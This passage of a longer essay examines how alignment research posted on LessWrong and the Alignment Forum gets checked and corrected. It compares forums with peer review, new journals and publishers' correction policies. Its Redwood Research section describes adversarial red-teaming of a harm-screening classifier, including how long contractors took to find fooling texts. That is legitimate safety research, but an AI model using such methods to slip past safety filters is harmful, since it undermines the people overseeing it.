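The trouble began with a different post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which John Wentworth and David Lorell published on 21 August 2025. It presented a theorem about three random variables. Two of them, X₁ and X₂, are observations, such as the readings of two thermometers in the same room. The third, Λ, could be the room's temperature to the nearest degree. You can learn almost as much about Λ from either thermometer alone as from both together.

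The theorem concerned a new variable, Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Because Λ′ is generated from X₂ alone, X₁ gives no further information about it once X₂ is known. According to the theorem, X₂ also gives almost no further information about Λ′ once X₁ is known. If the original errors, measured by KL divergence, were at most ε, the new error would be at most 9ε.

The proof had three steps:

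1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p, so anyone with a counterexample could shrink it into one with tiny errors. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, use the approximation KL(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².
3. The sum on the right is an ordinary squared distance, so the distances along a path can be added up. The path has three legs of at most √(ε/2) each, which gives 2 × (3√(ε/2))² = 9ε.

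Wentworth and Lorell also searched for bad cases numerically. The worst they reported was about 8ε, just inside the bound.

In the first comment, Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, wrote that the first step felt like magic and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", but that everything else made sense to him. In mid-October, he and Alfred Harwood posted a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. They had been working through the proof because they wanted a tighter bound.

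In their comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they also identified the mistake. The approximation in the second step works only if P/Q is close to 1, but the first step shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

For example, suppose an outcome has probability 100z under P and z under Q, and a second outcome has the remaining probability. When z is small, the true KL divergence is about 361.5z, but the approximation gives 162z. The approximation still gives less than half the true value if z is made a million times smaller.

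One of the two authors set aside the day to check, and kept a running log under the comment. In the first entry, they pointed out that the leftover terms in the approximation also shrink to zero, so the flaw might not be fatal. However, the main term shrinks just as fast. By the next entry they had accepted the problem, and two entries later they were more than 80% sure that it was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". Gillen and Harwood then found a family of cases in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger number would not save the theorem.

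Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar counterexamples but took them for rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood had worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step, so Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he reconsidered the proof. He and Harwood used software that works with exact expressions to avoid rounding errors, and the counterexample then led them to the mistake in the proof.

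The error was corrected after about eight weeks, much sooner than the KL formula in OpenAI's summarisation paper, which took three years. But the error had already spread. The day after the original post, the two authors relied on it in a proof of a larger result, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. On 4 September they announced a paper, *Natural Latents*, and described the larger result as proved.

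*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 31 October 2025) credited Gillen and Harwood and proved a similar theorem with a different measure of error, but left open whether that measure was the right one.

The larger result took until August 2026, when Lorell announced a proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026). He had produced it with language models and written it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The guaranteed bound was 1,771 times the original error instead of 9 times. Commenters lowered the factor to 698 and later to 96, and one reported that it can't go below 1.948.

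Lean provides an independent check here, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author intended. One commenter raised this concern, and another replied that they had independently written out the same conjecture without AI and that the new proof also worked for their version. Few disputes about AI can be settled this way, because most depend on experiments.

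### What the votes, links and edits showed

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the score, called karma, affects how prominently the sites show each one. Votes from users with more karma can count for more. The Forum keeps a separate score for votes by its own participants. Before anyone posted the counterexample, the resampling post had 68 points on LessWrong and 29 on the Forum.

These scores measure something like interest, and they hardly change when someone finds an error. The post with the larger result had 126 points before Gillen and Harwood's comment, and more than a month later it had 127. Most voters probably never went back, and some may reasonably have upvoted the post for its idea. A newcomer couldn't have learned from the score that the proof had failed.

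Readers can also vote on whether they agree with a comment, separately from its quality. People who think an objection is wrong can therefore still upvote it as useful, and other readers can see that it is contested. But voters don't have to give evidence for their agreement. For a technical claim such as Gillen and Harwood's, results from a handful of people who ran the code would be stronger evidence than agreement votes from fifty who found it plausible.

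Readers can also attach a comment to a particular passage, so when only one step of a long argument is wrong, the objection can appear beside that step. The counterexample was instead an ordinary comment at the bottom of the page, where a reader would find it only after reading the whole proof.

The sites automatically list later posts that link to an earlier one, with their titles, dates and scores. The list under the resampling post links to the replacement proof and a note from Harwood, and the one under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to the Lean proof. This is better than arXiv, where a reader has to search through citing papers. But the list mixes corrections with posts that only mention the result, and the titles don't always show which are which. For example, the words "Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence" in one title don't indicate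 that the original theorem was false.

Authors can edit their posts at any time, as on a blog, and readers may not notice a change unless the author adds a note. An old comment may then object to a sentence that is no longer in the post.

An author can also leave a wrong claim in a post uncorrected. In late November 2025, the body of the resampling post still contained the promise to "prove that claim", with no warning, more than a month after its authors had accepted the error. The post with the larger result now opens with a notice that one step was invalid, that the authors couldn't repair it, and that a new proof exists.

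### The annual Review

LessWrong also asks its users once a year to nominate, review and vote on posts from a given year. Posts have to be at least 12 months old, and the round for 2024 was due to finish in February 2026, according to a prediction-market page, *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*. By then, the posts were about 13 to 25 months old.

*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* give the numbers for the last two rounds.

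| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written that year | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Posts nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Posts with at least one review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Posts chosen for "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

In the 2024 round, 363 people voted, and the organisers gave more weight to votes from users with more voting power on the site. The numbers cover all subjects on LessWrong, including parenting and meditation, so only some of the reviews concern AI.

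Some of these reviews correct earlier posts. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed his own 2023 post, which criticized most of the usual reasons for doing interpretability research (the study of how neural networks work inside). He was still glad he had written it, "even if some of the claims are now incorrect". He had become more optimistic about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, a technique for picking out individual concepts in a model's internal activity.

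Another reviewer questioned an assumption in a post on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks generalise. The theory requires very smooth functions, but the widely used ReLU networks have kinks. The post treated this as unimportant, though the reviewer thought it might matter because the smooth alternatives look harder to calculate with.

Most reviews of alignment posts are less specific. Reviewers describe how often they refer to a post, whether its prediction came true, or how it changed the direction of a field. This helps readers learn which ideas proved useful, and few conferences ask authors to look back at their own papers this way. But the yearly review is a poor way to find errors. People nominate posts they valued, so a mistake in a post with few admirers will probably never come up for review. About 4% of posts from 2024 ended up with both a review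 and a positive vote total.

The Review is also deliberately delayed. If it keeps to its usual calendar, the resampling post will become eligible at the end of 2026, more than a year after Gillen and Harwood refuted it.

### Would reviewers check the details?

The LessWrong team reported that many people, including Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, wanted more of a review process for alignment research. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He agreed that much of the work was conceptually confused, or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix that only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he did not expect them to.

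He predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, whereas he usually finds discussion of the details useful. He wrote that comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong did not engage very well with details, and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, took the same view of a review process for the Forum.

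Another commenter thought forum discussions covered the importance of work much more than its methods, and proposed a review form with a separate section for each. Shah answered that academic reviewers mostly concentrate on the details, and ask only whether the work is new and addresses a problem the field already considers important. Alignment researchers have no such agreement about which problems matter, so a form would not necessarily stop them from debating importance.

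Someone else objected that reviewers don't need to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose an author's own checks leave 30 errors in a body of work. A weaker reviewer who catches 40% of them leaves 18, but one with the same blind spots as the author leaves all 30. Shah accepted the objection but still expected reviewers to miss the problems.

A member of the LessWrong team called the whole position "self-defeatingly wrong", arguing that people like Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they could write good reviews themselves, so the real obstacle was that they were busy and didn't expect the effort to achieve much. Shah partly agreed. He had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, though he guessed they were of little value to anyone except the posts' authors. The work he was most optimistic about usually appeared as papers,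 and he sent his feedback on those privately. He thought making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

The failure of the resampling theorem supports parts of both positions. Two commenters examined a proof in detail and caught an error that its authors had missed. But they were specialists who wanted to improve the result, not typical commenters, and even reading carefully, they found nothing wrong until they had a counterexample. One case also can't show how often this happens, and there seems to be no count of technical posts that have been checked as closely.

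The member of the LessWrong team conceded that detailed reviews are probably most useful soon after publication, and that a retrospective two years later is better suited to larger questions. Some posts have already had a detailed review in a private Google document before they go up. That can remove errors before anyone else sees them, but readers can't tell which posts were reviewed this way.

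## How unreviewed forum research fares

Nobody seems to have counted how many forum posts get as careful a reading as Gillen and Harwood gave the resampling theorem, how many become papers, or how often papers cite forum posts.

The existing data don't show how unreviewed forum research fares. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered forum posts and arXiv papers into one dataset for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), but they used it to map the field's topics and leading researchers, not to follow what became of particular posts. Citations to forum posts are hard to count because citation databases cover papers much better than web pages.

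Roughly estimating how many posts became papers would take little work. Someone could pick 200 at random from the roughly 2,000 posts on the Forum by late 2021 and search for a later paper based on each. If 20 had one, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. Counting substantive comments would take longer, because people would first have to agree on which ones qualify.

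Without such counts, people argue from well-known cases, which are a biased sample. If 1,000 posts make empirical claims, 300 of the claims are wrong, and checkers pick one post in ten at random, they will find about 30 errors and miss about 270. Real checkers prefer popular posts by established researchers, so the errors they find won't be typical. The four results traced here have the same bias because each has a documented follow-up, so they can show how a forum result gets settled but not how often that happens.

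### Black, white, mine and theirs

In a paper for ICLR 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs. The model saw only lists of moves, never a board. To find out whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, got about 20% of the squares wrong, while a nonlinear probe got fewer than 2% wrong. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

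On 29 March 2023, about five months after the preprint, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda disputed this on the Alignment Forum in "Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation". He had found that the model stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then

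colour = m × t

where +1 means black. A linear probe can read m directly, but it can't multiply m by t. Because the players take turns, m matches the colour only about half the time, so knowing m alone is useless for guessing colour. When Nanda trained a linear probe to tell "mine" from "theirs", it got nearly every square right. He also altered the activations along the direction the probe had found, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation.

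Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, who had also co-written the original Othello paper, posted a paper with the same claim that September. The peer-reviewed workshop BlackboxNLP published it in December, nine months after the forum post, with the claim intact. The forum post was already persuasive before review because its test was easy to repeat and had a clear result.

### A filter that was supposed to never fail

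Redwood Research trained a classifier to screen stories written by a language model and block any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. The team wanted a filter that, as far as they could tell, never failed. They used adversarial training, in which people search for texts that fool the classifier and researchers then train it on them.

Redwood announced the results on the Alignment Forum on 5 May 2022, alongside a preprint, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find a text that fooled the classifier. The time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that helped them search, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

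Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is progress, but the filter is still far from perfect. At those rates, ten people using the tool for eight hours would find about 185 failures, down from about 370.

On 16 September the team published "Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project" and admitted that it had fallen well short of its goal. The classifier still made mistakes on randomly sampled text. Adversarial training hadn't lowered that failure rate, and some egregious cases still got through. The team didn't claim to have shown that the approach fails, since better training choices might have worked. It also added a note to the May post saying the tone had been too positive for fairly weak results.

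NeurIPS published the paper the same year. According to its abstract, the training made the classifier more robust "without affecting in-distribution performance", meaning results on ordinary text stayed the same. The September post treats the same finding as a disappointment, because the team had hoped that failures on ordinary text would disappear too. The second post is a critique rather than a refutation, because it didn't require changing any of the paper's numbers. Reviewers could have checked every figure in the paper and still missed the problem, because only the team knew how far the result fell short of its hopes.

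### Errors that looked worse than random

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction, and nearly all of the f values are zero. Researchers hope each direction stands for one recognisable concept. The sum never matches x exactly. On 29 March 2024 Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a study of how much this error matters in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model.

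Gurnee replaced the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. As a baseline, he replaced x with a random point at the same distance from it. The SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. He called the errors "pathological", said he didn't know the cause, and made his conclusions conditional on other people replicating the result.

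In October 2024 Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim posted a preprint, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, that used a different baseline. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a step in a completely random direction is unnatural and may have little effect on the model. When Lee and Heimersheim used random changes that better matched the statistics of real activations, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

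A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions. Suppose the model responds to only 192 of them, and the shift in its predictions is proportional to the squared length of the error within those 192. On average, a quarter of a random error's squared length lies there. An SAE error of the same length that lies entirely within them would therefore shift the predictions four times as much. That is close to the top of Gurnee's range, and it doesn't require a fault in the SAE.

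Gurnee's measurements still hold, but his explanation of them looks doubtful. The correction came about six and a half months later in a preprint, so no editor or committee ruled on it. Someone could also dispute Lee and Heimersheim's choice of baseline.

### A popular tool loses to a simple one

Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in SAEs and released a large public collection of them in 2024. On 26 March 2025 it posted "Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research" on the Alignment Forum. The team had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the detectors' training data, such as jailbreaks.

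The test compared two kinds of detector. One was an ordinary linear probe, which works directly on the activations:

score = w · x + b

The other took a weighted sum of only a few of the SAE's f values. The linear probe did better, especially on unfamiliar messages. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The probe may have done better because an SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, which may include some of the useful signal. The team decided to put less effort into SAE research, though it didn't call SAEs useless.

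ICML 2025 accepted at least two papers with similar findings, despite the indifferent reviewers that Schaeffer and colleagues complain about. AxBench, by a group based at Stanford, found that SAEs were not competitive with simpler methods at detecting concepts or steering a model's output. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with standard ones on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage. Two members of the DeepMind team, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent.

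These papers make the forum result easier to believe. They also suggest that conference reviewers will accept a negative result if the method is popular enough. The lab's decision to move its researchers to other work would probably have stayed private without the post. Knowing about such a decision is useful for a student choosing a thesis topic, but conference papers rarely include that information.

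### What outside reviewers could add

David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises effective altruism (a movement that funds a lot of AI safety work), argued in 2023 that blog and forum posts are no substitute for peer-reviewed research. He objects mainly that comments arrive after publication, most commenters aren't specialists, and nobody can reject a post or require changes. He also thinks people soften their criticism when authors and funders can see their names. He adds that most scholars won't read work that hasn't passed review, however good it is.

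As evidence that review works, Thorstad cites a study of American medical research grants from 1980 to 2005, in which projects with better review scores produced more papers and citations. Another study found that referees' recommendations at four leading economics journals predicted citations. But citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. OpenAI's summarisation paper would count as a success by this standard, although it contains the faulty KL formula. Thorstad's claim that authors can't revise a post in response to comments is also too strong, since forum authors can edit at any time, as Redwood did.

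His point about anonymity is stronger. Pseudonyms are common on LessWrong, but a critic who makes a detailed technical objection may be easy to recognise in a small field, and some readers decide who gets grants and jobs.

Sebastian Farquhar, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, made a more practical case for review in a LessWrong discussion in early 2023. He thought it would make authors write more clearly, help groups use each other's work, catch some errors and identify the most important results. Some people had told him that alignment researchers already get good feedback by sending drafts to colleagues, but he doubted it. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to give, so he expected researchers to ask for too little of it and get even less. He worried that groups would become cliques that felt good about their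 own work, and that people in a hurry would make serious mistakes in logic.

He also gave the best reasons for researchers to avoid existing venues. They are slow, and four months is considered a good turnaround. Few of their reviewers know alignment, so reviews are often careless or focus on side issues. Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write papers that machine learning conferences accept. His solution was a journal that paid for careful reviews, rejected unsuitable papers within a week and returned initial reviews within two weeks.

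One reader replied that a new journal would split people's attention, and that it would be better to pay for high-quality reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the audience already was. Another pointed to arguments that peer review is a large part of what is wrong with science.

The four traced results give some support to both sides. A reviewer who knew the geometry of activations might have asked Gurnee for a better baseline before he posted. But ICLR's reviewers accepted the Othello paper with its claim about nonlinearity, which a forum post corrected. Redwood's authors corrected themselves on the forum in the same year that NeurIPS published their paper.

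### Reviews without a journal

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review posts on the Forum itself to learn what peer review for alignment would look like. One post they chose was Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which is about what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power.

The posts were already public, so the reviewers couldn't block publication or require changes. The exercise also didn't lead to a permanent system. In early 2023 a developer of the site was still hesitant to set up anything official, partly because the field had no shared standards of quality.

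ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment, reviewed papers for a published proceedings and offered to pay the reviewers. The organisers, who later founded the Alignment Journal, described the payments in April 2026. Reviewers earned $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and the total cost was roughly $850 per paper.

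The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference. The deadline may have motivated them as much as the money did. At that point the organisers hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether paying improves reviews.

A paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory shows what the reviewer abstracts can add. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. Wei Dai proposed the theory on LessWrong in 2009. According to Demski's abstract, the first published proofs that an agent using it wouldn't want to switch to another theory did not appear until 2025.

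Demski wrote that those proofs were unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and he offered a new attempt. In his signed reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions, and that the framework assumes copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. Neither warning appears in Demski's abstract.

### The Alignment Journal

In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open to all submissions. It had previously invited selected authors to submit. Eight senior editors, most of them university researchers, make the scholarly decisions. Donations fund the journal, so authors pay no fees.

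The Alignment Journal asks for work on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI. It welcomes negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published results. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample would fit well if they wrote it up as a paper.

The other forum results traced here would have a harder time getting into the journal. Its editors decline, without review, most interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also decline attack and defence results that don't engage with theory. They would probably decline both Redwood's classifier and the DeepMind team's comparison of probes. Soon after announcing the journal, one of its founders said it had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments. The journal therefore gives theory a place to be reviewed,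 but much of the experimental work on the Forum still has to go to machine learning conferences.

The Alignment Journal plans to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper, as at ODYSSEY, alongside the authors' abstract. It published these plans in April and called them tentative. The summaries would be one to three paragraphs long, cover caveats and earlier work, and help readers decide whether to read the paper. ODYSSEY instructed its reviewers to describe a weakness explicitly instead of just calling something weak.

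The authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can ask for changes. If they can't persuade the reviewers or editors, they can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes neither it nor the summary. The editors plan to look for compromise wording first, and ODYSSEY had very little conflict of this kind.

Even so, the rule means that the harshest summaries are the most likely to go unpublished. The journal requires every submission to be on a preprint server such as arXiv, so the paper would stay public without the criticism. A journal that prints a comment on a paper doesn't let the paper's authors block it. Readers could still notice that a paper on the journal's list of submissions under review never appeared in the journal, but they couldn't tell whether the editors had rejected it or the authors had withdrawn it.

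Under the April plan, a reviewer whose critical summary vanished with a withdrawn paper could still publish the objection on arXiv or a blog, though signing it would end their anonymity. The confidentiality rules let reviewers adapt their own comments and post them elsewhere, but not the authors' replies. During review, reviewers are anonymous and their discussion with the authors is private. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, and they can choose whether to sign the summary.

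### What a review earns

The April plan included a trial schedule of payments:

fee = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the summary

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, "pages" excludes appendices, and "weeks early" is measured from a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper, the part in brackets is $500. A reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review submitted one week early, and $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500 for an excellent review submitted two weeks early with the summary. If two other reviewers did ordinary work a week early, the journal would pay $2,700 in total, slightly less than the roughly $3,000 per paper that its founders consider reasonable.

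The formula mostly rewards care over speed. A review can be at most four weeks early, which adds $400, while an excellent review earns a bonus equal to the part in brackets. For any paper longer than 15 pages, an excellent review on the last day therefore earns more than an ordinary one on the first day. For a five-page paper, the excellence bonus is only $200, the same as for being two weeks early.

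Leaving appendices out of the page count that sets reviewers' pay is riskier for a journal that will publish a lot of theory, because many of the proofs will be in the appendices. A reviewer who spends three days on a 40-page appendix earns nothing extra for it unless the editor rates the whole review excellent. The founders have said they may adjust the page count for long appendices.

They also list ways payment could go wrong. Reviewers may argue about their ratings, or suspect that positive reviews earn more. Editors may favour friends. Some people can't accept the money, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas, though the journal would offer to donate their fees to charity. In October the journal still promised payment and a bonus for early reviews on its website, but gave no amounts.

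### Four papers and nine reviewers

On the day submissions opened to everyone, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review. It hadn't published its total number of submissions, which could be higher because it planned to list papers only after an editor had decided they were worth reviewing.

Two of the four papers show how ideas move from forums and preprints into a journal. "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" gives a mathematical model of Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern, set out in a 2009 blog post, that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values could produce a terrible outcome. The other extends a theorem about when capable agents must contain a model of their world, and drops two of the original's assumptions.

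The journal had found three of the nine reviewers needed for the four papers, and two papers had none. It's too early to judge a journal that has just opened, and the remaining places may fill quickly because anyone can volunteer through the website. But Farquhar's worry about the shortage of qualified reviewers applies to a specialist journal as well as to conferences. The Alignment Journal cites a survey in which 75% of journal editors called finding willing reviewers the hardest part of their job.

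Language models may help a little. The editors plan to use them to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields, and may buy a report on each paper from a specialised AI reviewing service, for about $30 each. Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

The largest trial so far suggests that AI reviews add to human review more than they replace it. AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review. In a survey, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI caught problems people would struggle to find, and 49.4% said it missed things people would catch. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

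## Whether readers of the original paper see the criticism

Reviewers who catch an error before publication spare later readers from it. Criticism made after publication has to reach people who may find the paper years later and by different routes. *Privacy for Free*, which won a prize at ICML 2022, is a useful test of whether it does, because Carlini and colleagues posted a detailed refutation of the paper within four months.

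### Five ways to reach a disputed paper

*No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free: How does Dataset Condensation Help Privacy"*, by Carlini and colleagues, contains the full title of the paper it refutes, so a reader who searches for that title has a good chance of seeing the refutation as well. Other criticisms are harder to find this way. The title of the min-p critique shares little more than the method's name with that of the paper it criticises, and Jordan's thread about Sophia has no title.

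The search engine also affects which copy the student reads. PMLR warns authors that Google often indexes only part of a large volume in the first months after publication, so a search may return the arXiv preprint but not the published paper. The ACL Anthology cannot control how search engines treat its corrections.

Medicine has solved part of this problem. PubMed, the main search engine for medical research, links articles and their erratum notices to each other if the notice was published since 2015, as it already did for retractions, according to infoDOCKET's *Research Databases* (2015). This works because journals issue formal notices, which the big machine learning conferences rarely do.

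If the student goes to arXiv, they will see little sign of the refutation. In March 2025 the page listed one version of *Privacy for Free*, dated 1 June 2022, so Dong and colleagues had not revised the preprint in the two and a half years since the refutation. The abstract still included their claim to have proved that a single person's data has a limited effect on the trained model. A persistent reader could find the refutation through the optional tools further down the page, including scite, which sorts citations by whether the citing text supports or disputes a paper.

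In January 2026, PMLR's proceedings page for *Privacy for Free* had only the title, authors, abstract and citation formats, with no notice of any criticism. Orabona disputed the claim of *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* to be first, but its page looked the same in March 2026. PMLR's ready-made citation for each paper includes the full abstract, so people who import it into their reference software save the disputed claim along with the title.

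An OpenReview page can show criticism, such as Kirsch's comment on the Rho-1 paper, but many people never open it. ICML's new policy of releasing reviews doesn't help readers of a paper from 2022.

A saved PDF doesn't change when the paper is corrected, so at best it can help the reader look for a correction. arXiv stamps the version number on the first page, which readers can compare with the current version. TMLR requires the final PDF of each accepted paper to link to its review page, where any later correction or retraction notice will appear. The ACL Anthology marks the first page of a revised paper, but only people who download it again will see the mark. Its PDFs of whole volumes still contain the original papers because the staff can't currently regenerate them.

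### Who can change the published copy

NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference, according to its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). The handbook's rules for authors include no way to add an erratum after that. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status if the authors broke its code of ethics or if none of them presented the paper in person.

A paper may also be removed for invented references. The handbook treats them as a breach of the code of conduct, and The Decoder reports that NeurIPS and ICLR both consider them grounds for rejection or retraction. In practice the conference might be lenient, since computer scientists still disagree about the penalty. But under the written rules, an author who misses the conference or cites a non-existent article risks a heavier penalty than one whose main theorem is false.

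PMLR leaves the decision to change a paper to the volume's editors (six for the ICML 2022 proceedings). Someone with an editor's permission submits the change on GitHub, a site for sharing files and tracking changes to them, and reports who gave permission and why. The rules don't limit these requests to authors, but in practice only an author is likely to supply a corrected PDF. GitHub keeps a public history of the changes, but PMLR's instructions don't call for a notice on the paper's page or describe a procedure for retraction.

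Authors can request an erratum or a revision at the ACL Anthology. A revision usually doesn't point out the original's errors, so the summary that comes with it may be the only explanation a reader gets. *Requesting Corrections* doesn't describe any check on whether the correction is right.

When a paper is retracted, the Anthology stamps "RETRACTED" on every page and crosses out the title. It also stops providing the files that researchers use to import a reference, so anyone who still wants to cite the paper has to type in the reference by hand.

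TMLR gives its editors the most power over published papers. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, authors can ask to change a published paper in exceptional cases, and the editors-in-chief can ask the editor who handled it to judge whether the changes are correct. Significant changes go into a section of the paper called "Post-Publication Changes". The editors-in-chief also post a public comment describing any change, and the old versions stay visible. They can retract a paper themselves if its findings are wrong, even if the error was honest.

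| Publisher | Change to a paper | Who approves it | Retraction for honest error | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Minor edits soon after the conference | NeurIPS sets the limits | No procedure in the author rules | No notice required |
| PMLR (for ICML) | New PDF | A volume editor | No procedure described | Change history on GitHub |
| ACL Anthology | Erratum or revision | Anthology staff | The director, often with the chairs | Notice on the paper's page, with the original still linked |
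| TMLR | Revision in exceptional cases | Editors-in-chief | Authors or editors-in-chief | Public comment, old versions and a section in the paper |

NeurIPS, PMLR, the ACL Anthology and TMLR don't let outsiders attach criticism to a published paper. An outsider can report misconduct to NeurIPS, ask a PMLR editor for help or write to the ACL Anthology's director. An outsider has the best chance of a result at TMLR, because its editors can act without the authors' consent. TMLR's three editors-in-chief serve renewable terms of up to five years, so a critic who writes in 2028 about a 2026 paper will probably find someone responsible for it.

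Some publishers don't think a conference paper should change. In its reply to Haroz, who wanted to correct his own paper, IEEE called the proceedings a "snapshot" and said each author was responsible for the paper's accuracy when it came out. That is a reasonable description of a historical record, but people also use conference papers as current evidence, and a link to a correction would leave the original paper unchanged.

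### Whether criticism changes citations

Even a criticism that readers can find may not change what they cite. The clearest evidence comes from psychology. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel followed the citations of 98 articles that selective psychology journals had published in 2008 and that a large project had tried to replicate, reporting its results in 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by only 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited one of the original studies also cited the replication.

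*Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of papers that passed and failed replication projects covering psychology, economics and general science journals. The papers that failed had more citations, and the gap didn't change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure. Perhaps surprising results attract more citations and are also more likely to be wrong.

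Retractions reduce citations much more than failed replications do. In *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community* (2012), Furman, Jensen and Murray compared biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar articles that had not been retracted, and estimated that retraction cut an article's annual citations by about 65%. At these rates, an article with 100 citations a year would keep about 35 after a retraction, but 91 to 95 after a failed replication.

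One likely reason is that a retraction notice appears on the original article and in databases such as PubMed, while a failed replication is usually published as a separate article. The comparison doesn't prove this, because journals often retract papers for fraud, which gives people a stronger reason to stop citing them than one failed experiment does. The studies also cover different fields and periods.

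Many authors overlook retractions as well. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Researchers who knew about a retraction had probably stopped citing the paper and so don't appear in the sample, which means the figure doesn't show what share of researchers ignore retractions.

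There is less evidence on machine learning. Edward Raff's *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) modelled how quickly papers gain citations instead of comparing totals. He found that reproducible papers probably get more citations in medicine and machine learning, but found no relationship in some other fields. This is mildly encouraging, but people may cite reproducible papers more simply because they are easier to build on. A study of the effect of criticism would have to compare citations before and after the criticism appeared, with similar uncriticised papers as a control.

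### Doc2Vec

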